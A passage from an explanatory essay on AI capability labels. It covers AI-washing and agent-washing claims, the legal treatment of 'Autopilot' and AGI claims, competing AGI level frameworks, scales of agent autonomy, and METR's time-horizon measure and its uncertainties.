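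Reporters widely repeated the figure of 130, but Gartner's announcement did not name the 130 or explain how its analysts had identified them. The figure is best read as an informed opinion from people who see many sales presentations. Gartner has an interest in the matter because it sells advice to buyers trying to tell real agents from false ones, and the version of the announcement that BizTechReports carried promoted a Gartner conference on the subject. None of this makes the estimate wrong. Gartner also advises technology sellers, which might give it reasons to be gentler with them.

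A later warning from Gartner (2026) was easier to check because it listed what truly autonomous supply chain planning would have to do without human intervention: generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out. Gartner judged that most products could not yet do this and that sellers who promised it before 2027 were overstating what was possible. Buyers can ask to see each of the three steps in a demonstration.

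In Gartner (2025), 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using sellers' agents said the agents fell short of the promised business performance. But half of the leaders also said their own organisations lacked the technology and data to use agents properly. The survey is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the disappointment may have come from good agents in unprepared companies.

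### Fact, name and sales talk

American law treats a statement such as "our product uses AI" as a claim of fact. An investigator can check it by examining the software, and a company whose statement is false has little defense. A product name is harder to judge because it may have several meanings. The regulator then has to decide what a reasonable customer would understand by it, given the rest of the advertising, as the judge did with "Autopilot".

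Claims that AGI has arrived are even harder to punish. Courts generally allow "puffery", which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, such as "the best coffee in the world". They also protect sincere opinions more than statements of fact, and Brockman clearly gave an opinion when he told reporters that he personally thought "we're there". No court is known to have ruled on whether a claim of AGI can be deceptive.

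In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for investors, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can still be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that told investors "we believe our model is AGI" while hiding internal tests in which the model failed at most office work could be liable. A company could also be liable if it said its model met a specific definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, because that claim could be checked against evidence.

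Penalties for misleading labels may push sellers from false numbers to vague praise. Regulators acted against Workado over a precise figure that others could test, while a company that calls its detector "revolutionary" risks very little. Such a shift would reduce false statements without telling buyers any more about the product.

### What the penalties changed

The Tesla case is good evidence that a threatened penalty can change wording. Tesla dropped the name Autopilot, which it had used since 2014, from its California marketing within the 60 days. The evidence about "Supervised" is weaker, since Tesla added the word while it faced customer lawsuits as well as the DMV case. Tesla may also have had a financial motive. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and the next month it moved Full Self-Driving to a $99 monthly subscription.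 Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* suggests that the change may have been partly a way to steer owners towards the paid product.

Companies also change their wording without being punished. Waymo stopped describing its cars as "self-driving", according to a legislative analysis cited in CleanTechnica's *California Bans Deceptive Self-Driving Claims* (2022), although its cars do drive themselves. The same article reports that California legislators passed a 2022 law against misleading names for driver assistance because the DMV had not enforced its existing rule. Slow enforcement is a serious weakness when products change quickly. The DMV took more than three and a half years to get a result after its first accusations, and an AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

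Nobody seems to have measured whether buyers' beliefs changed. Experiments show that people expect more of a system called "Autopilot", but not that removing the name corrects the beliefs of people who have heard it for a decade. Researchers could repeat the American telephone surveys and compare the answers with those from before 2026, but it would be hard to separate the effect of removing the name from the effect of news about the case.

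Evidence on safety is also missing. A fall in crashes after February 2026 would not be enough to show that the new name improved safety, because Tesla keeps updating its software and drivers are gaining experience with it. Tesla had also recalled two million vehicles in 2023, after the federal safety regulator found that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. The recall targeted what drivers could do with the system, so it might affect safety more than a new name would.

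There is no reliable count of AI-washing claims from before and after the SEC and FTC cases. The fines were small for an industry in which a start-up can raise tens of millions of dollars, but a fraud charge against a founder may frighten other founders more than a fine. Gartner was still warning about agent washing two years after the SEC's first settlements, so those cases did not end the wider practice.

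In June 2026, six months after the finding against Tesla, a bill before the California legislature still used the term "advanced autonomous driving system" for technology that included driver assistance of the kind Tesla sells. In *SB 1315* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation objected that this would in effect make virtually every new car an autonomous vehicle, and cited the Tesla finding. The committee proposed replacing the term with "advanced driver assistance system", defined by an engineering standard.

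## Can a standard vocabulary replace the labels?

SAE International, a professional association of engineers, first published the car industry's shared scale for driving automation, J3016, in 2014, long before a California judge ruled against the name "Autopilot". The scale is the longest test so far of whether a standard vocabulary can replace misleading labels, and people who design scales for AI often cite it as their model.

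### Levels of driving automation

| Level | What the system does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing while it is on |
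| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe how the car and the person divide the driving. They don't measure how well the car drives, so a Level 4 system can drive worse than a Level 2 system.

Regulators found the scale useful. The American federal safety regulator adopted it in 2016 in place of its own, and since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' AI agents by risk, cites J3016 as an example of a scale that regulators can base rules on.

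Product names kept misleading buyers, though, because J3016 is voluntary and companies could ignore its advice against words such as "self-driving". In 2020 Tesla told the California DMV that its feature for city streets was a Level 2 system, while customers knew it as Full Self-Driving.

From the level, those customers would have learned the most important thing, that they had to watch the road, but not whether they could take their hands off the wheel. All five systems in the IIHS survey of product names were at Level 2, but only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving.

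### A grid for AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes levels for AGI like those J3016 defines for automated driving. It rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

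| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
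| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people it is compared with. From Level 2 up, those people must have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent writers.

The grid can settle some arguments about words. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the early language models were already AGI, is describing Level 1. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at about Level 4. People using these two definitions could agree on what a system does and see that they were using "AGI" for different levels.

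But the grid does not include a method for rating a particular system. A general system has to reach the standard on "most" cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage, though they expect it to be very high but probably not 100%. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list, and they describe their own ratings of systems as approximate.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the DeepMind grid makes generality all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

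A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users found it too hard to write the instructions that produced the best pictures.

### Totals and profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the levels with a score. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which abilities tend to go together in human test results. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

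GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but its results were very uneven across domains. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27%, with zeros in four domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, but doubling the weight of the three memory domains would lower GPT-5's total only from 57% to 50% and GPT-4's from 27% to 25%. To bring GPT-5 down to about 32%, memory storage alone would have to account for half of the available points.

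A more serious problem is that any total lets a strength make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however fast it is. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total, though a single figure such as 57% is much easier to fit in a headline.

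Google DeepMind's newer framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Testers would give the same private tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile showing the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty, with no total score.

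Under this framework, a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses." A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. Burnell and colleagues don't treat even 99th-percentile scores on all ten as proof of AGI, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

So far they have published profiles only of imaginary systems. Several faculties still lack good tests, and 吴 reports that DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 for new ones.

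The two DeepMind schemes also base their percentiles on different groups of people. In mathematics, the 60th percentile of adults with a secondary education is a far lower standard than the 60th percentile of people with mathematical skills. A company could move a system up the scale just by changing the comparison group.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers. There are nine scales, each with five levels, and the top level means full human equivalence. Unlike the other schemes, the indicators have separate scales for physical abilities, one for handling objects and one for robotic intelligence. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the first release in June 2025.

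That release put AI systems between levels 2 and 3. Each level has a short description of what systems can do "accurately and consistently", which a minister can understand more easily than a benchmark score. But the ratings go out of date quickly. These predate every 2026 model, and the OECD was still working out a regular procedure for updating them.

### One invented system, several names

Suppose testers compare an AI system with skilled adults on ten families of tasks. It reaches the 99th percentile in six families, the 60th in two and the 20th in two. The test results are the same in every row of this table.

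| Rule | Deciding figure | What to call the system |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, if "most" means more than half | 99th percentile in six families | Virtuoso AGI |
| Levels of AGI, if "most" means at least eight in ten | 60th percentile or better in eight families | Competent AGI |
| Average, as in *A Definition of AGI* | (6 × 99 + 2 × 60 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10 = 75.4 | 75%, so not AGI |
| Weakest family | 20th percentile | Emerging AGI at best |

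(The third row treats percentiles as points. Hendrycks and colleagues actually give points for particular tasks.)

A company could advertise this system as "Virtuoso AGI" and a critic could call it "Emerging" without either misreporting a result. The company would have the weaker case, because Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high percentage. If it means nine families in ten, the system is Emerging on their grid.

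The rules also reward different improvements. Raising the two middling families to the 99th percentile would lift the average to 83.2, and raising the two weakest to the 60th would lift it to 83.4. Only the second change would make the system Competent under the weakest-family rule. A developer scored on the average can therefore raise its score by improving something other than the hardest problem.

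*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes the stricter kind of scheme, in which a system reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family. This guards against hidden gaps, but it is harsher than the way we judge people. Many brilliant scientists would be at the 20th percentile for something, but we wouldn't call them "emerging". The rule makes sense for a system that has to work alone, because one missing ability can ruin a whole job. The full list of results is more useful than any of the four level names when people use a system only for what it does well.

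### Who is in charge of an agent

The label "agent" needs a different kind of scale, because buyers want to know how much they will have to supervise the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role and illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request, for instance by suggesting searches.
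2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user only signs off on important actions or removes obstacles, such as a missing password.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot direct it.

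In this scheme, autonomy is the developer's decision, not a measure of ability. A very capable agent that checks with its user before every step has little autonomy, while a simple program that runs unattended has a lot. This definition corrects a common mistake in advertising, which is to use "autonomous" to suggest that a product is good.

Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it without any help, then add more user involvement in each round until it passed. This test partly measures capability, which they distinguish from autonomy. An agent that never consults the user and usually fails is fully autonomous by their definition, but it would fail the level 5 round.

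Morris and colleagues also have a scale of autonomy, with levels named for the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The newer scale uses some of the same words with different meanings. "Consultant" is level 2 on the DeepMind scale, where the person consults the AI, but level 3 on the newer scale, where the AI consults the person. A contract for a "consultant-level agent" would therefore need to specify the scale.

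ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard published in 2022, defines some of these words. It defines an AI agent roughly as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which covers a good deal of ordinary software. It describes general AI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. The standard helps engineers from different companies understand each other, but it doesn't specify how many tasks make a range broad or what score is satisfactory, so nobody could use it to decide whether Astra was AGI.

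### A length of time in place of a name

METR's time horizon describes a model's capability by the length of tasks it can complete, instead of a named level. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defining it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

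METR measures an AI model's time horizon in three steps, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. First, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Next, it runs the model six times on each task. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages.

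| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 5 hours | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Too long to measure reliably | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The GPT-5 figures, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported when they came out, show how much the success rate matters. The best-known figure, over two hours, is the length of task at which GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 1. For an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, tasks have to be about five and a half times shorter. On this kind of curve, shortening them by the same factor again, to about four and a half minutes, raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. A buyer who needs work to be right nearly every time should therefore think of GPT-5 as a model for very short tasks.

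The choice of success rate can change which model is ahead. When METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, the model had the longest 50% horizon METR had published. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which third a task belongs to can predict the result much better than someone who knows only the horizon.

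### How a measurement turns back into a label

A model's time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs, as Donahue (2026) explains in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*. The most common misunderstanding is that a model with a 16-hour horizon can work for 16 hours, and Donahue's title encourages that reading. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

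Readers can also mistake "an eight-hour horizon" for the ability to do a day's work at any job. METR rejects this reading because its tasks come mainly from software and related fields and have answers a program can check. The people who supplied the completion times were new to each task, more like freelancers on their first day than experienced employees. METR adds that models do worse when the work is messy or when a person judges the result as a whole.

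The term "time horizon" has started to spread to other measurements. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures Astra's horizon when it cannot write out its reasoning, using a different collection of tests. That is worth measuring, but "Astra's time horizon" could now refer to either figure. A horizon reported without the tasks, success rate and test conditions is just another capability label, and readers may trust it more because it is a number.

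METR has tried to widen what it measures. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Readers could have learned little about work of that kind from a long time horizon on checkable tasks.

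### How exact are the figures?

A horizon reported as "2 hours 17 minutes" is less precise than it looks. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting an error in its analysis.

The human times are another source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for errors in those times. A systematic error as large as the normal differences between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anywhere from 52 minutes to over four and a half hours. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model.

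Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard steps for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, uses a different definition of horizon: the point at which a model's success rate falls below that of people. Its headline figure is more than 800,000 years, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes if well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's testers did. The post warns against reading too much into such figures.

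A single index can mislead even when it is measured well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The two models that led Epoch's capabilities index had about the same score on it, but they were 17 points apart on the tasks. Both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

These errors don't justify going back to adjectives. Critics could find and measure them only because METR had published its method and its tasks' results, whereas nobody can calculate a margin of error for a phrase like "the AGI era". Still, a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a figure to the nearest minute, and the OECD's broad levels have the advantage of avoiding false precision.

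### Old tests and interested examiners

A scale can be no better than the tests behind it, and tests quickly become too easy for new models. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score too highly for the test to separate them. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger collection as nearly saturated.

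Morris and colleagues would keep a "living" benchmark current by adding tasks, but a system rated Competent in 2026 may then have passed an easier test than one rated Competent in 2028. METR's experience suggests this is manageable. When it changed its tasks, it measured 14 models again, and most of the new horizons were within the margins of error of the old ones. The OECD has a harder problem at the top of its scales, where adequate tests often don't exist yet.

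Independence is harder to achieve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of AGI and notes that the choice of benchmarks, the certification and any future revision of the Levels of AGI all remain linked to the laboratory that wrote them. Google sells AI models, so it would be setting the tests for its own products. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google, accept the need for independence and call for a third party to audit both the tasks and the results. An outside auditor would help with the scoring, but Google would still have the advantage of having chosen what is tested.

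LaCroix and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a standard vocabulary would help, because glosslighting depends on having a narrow technical definition to retreat to. A company could advertise "Expert AGI" and cite the DeepMind grid when someone complains. The OECD's numbered levels are less open to this, because "level 3 in problem solving" has no exciting everyday meaning. For the same reason, companies are unlikely to use the phrase in advertising, so they may not adopt the levels voluntarily.

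### Where people use the scales

When the Levels of AGI came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark hoped in his newsletter, Import AI (2023), that people who needed to define AGI in policy could point to it. The main laws on advanced models, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, instead use counts of training operations as thresholds, which need no agreement on what general intelligence is.

Morris and colleagues also suggested that companies publish a model's mix of levels in its documentation. That would require comparisons with people, which launch results often lack. For example, nobody could assign Astra a level for office workflows without a human score to compare with its result.

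Other scales have practical uses. The TrustX framework uses the five user roles from Feng and colleagues, with stricter controls at the higher levels. The OECD compares its nine indicators with the abilities that occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a small gap between the two means that an occupation is more exposed to current AI, but it does not predict that the jobs will disappear.

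Forecasters have gone furthest toward a standard vocabulary. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks directly about METR's time horizon. The panel's criteria for AGI, which require a system to beat a professional who outperforms 90% of colleagues, closely resemble the Expert level of the DeepMind grid. But Morris and colleagues think the lower, Competent level is probably the best match for many existing definitions of AGI.

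"Competent AGI" has already acquired a second meaning. In the DeepMind grid, the term means a system that is competent at most cognitive tasks, but Forrester applied it to Astra to mean a closely supervised system in one field.
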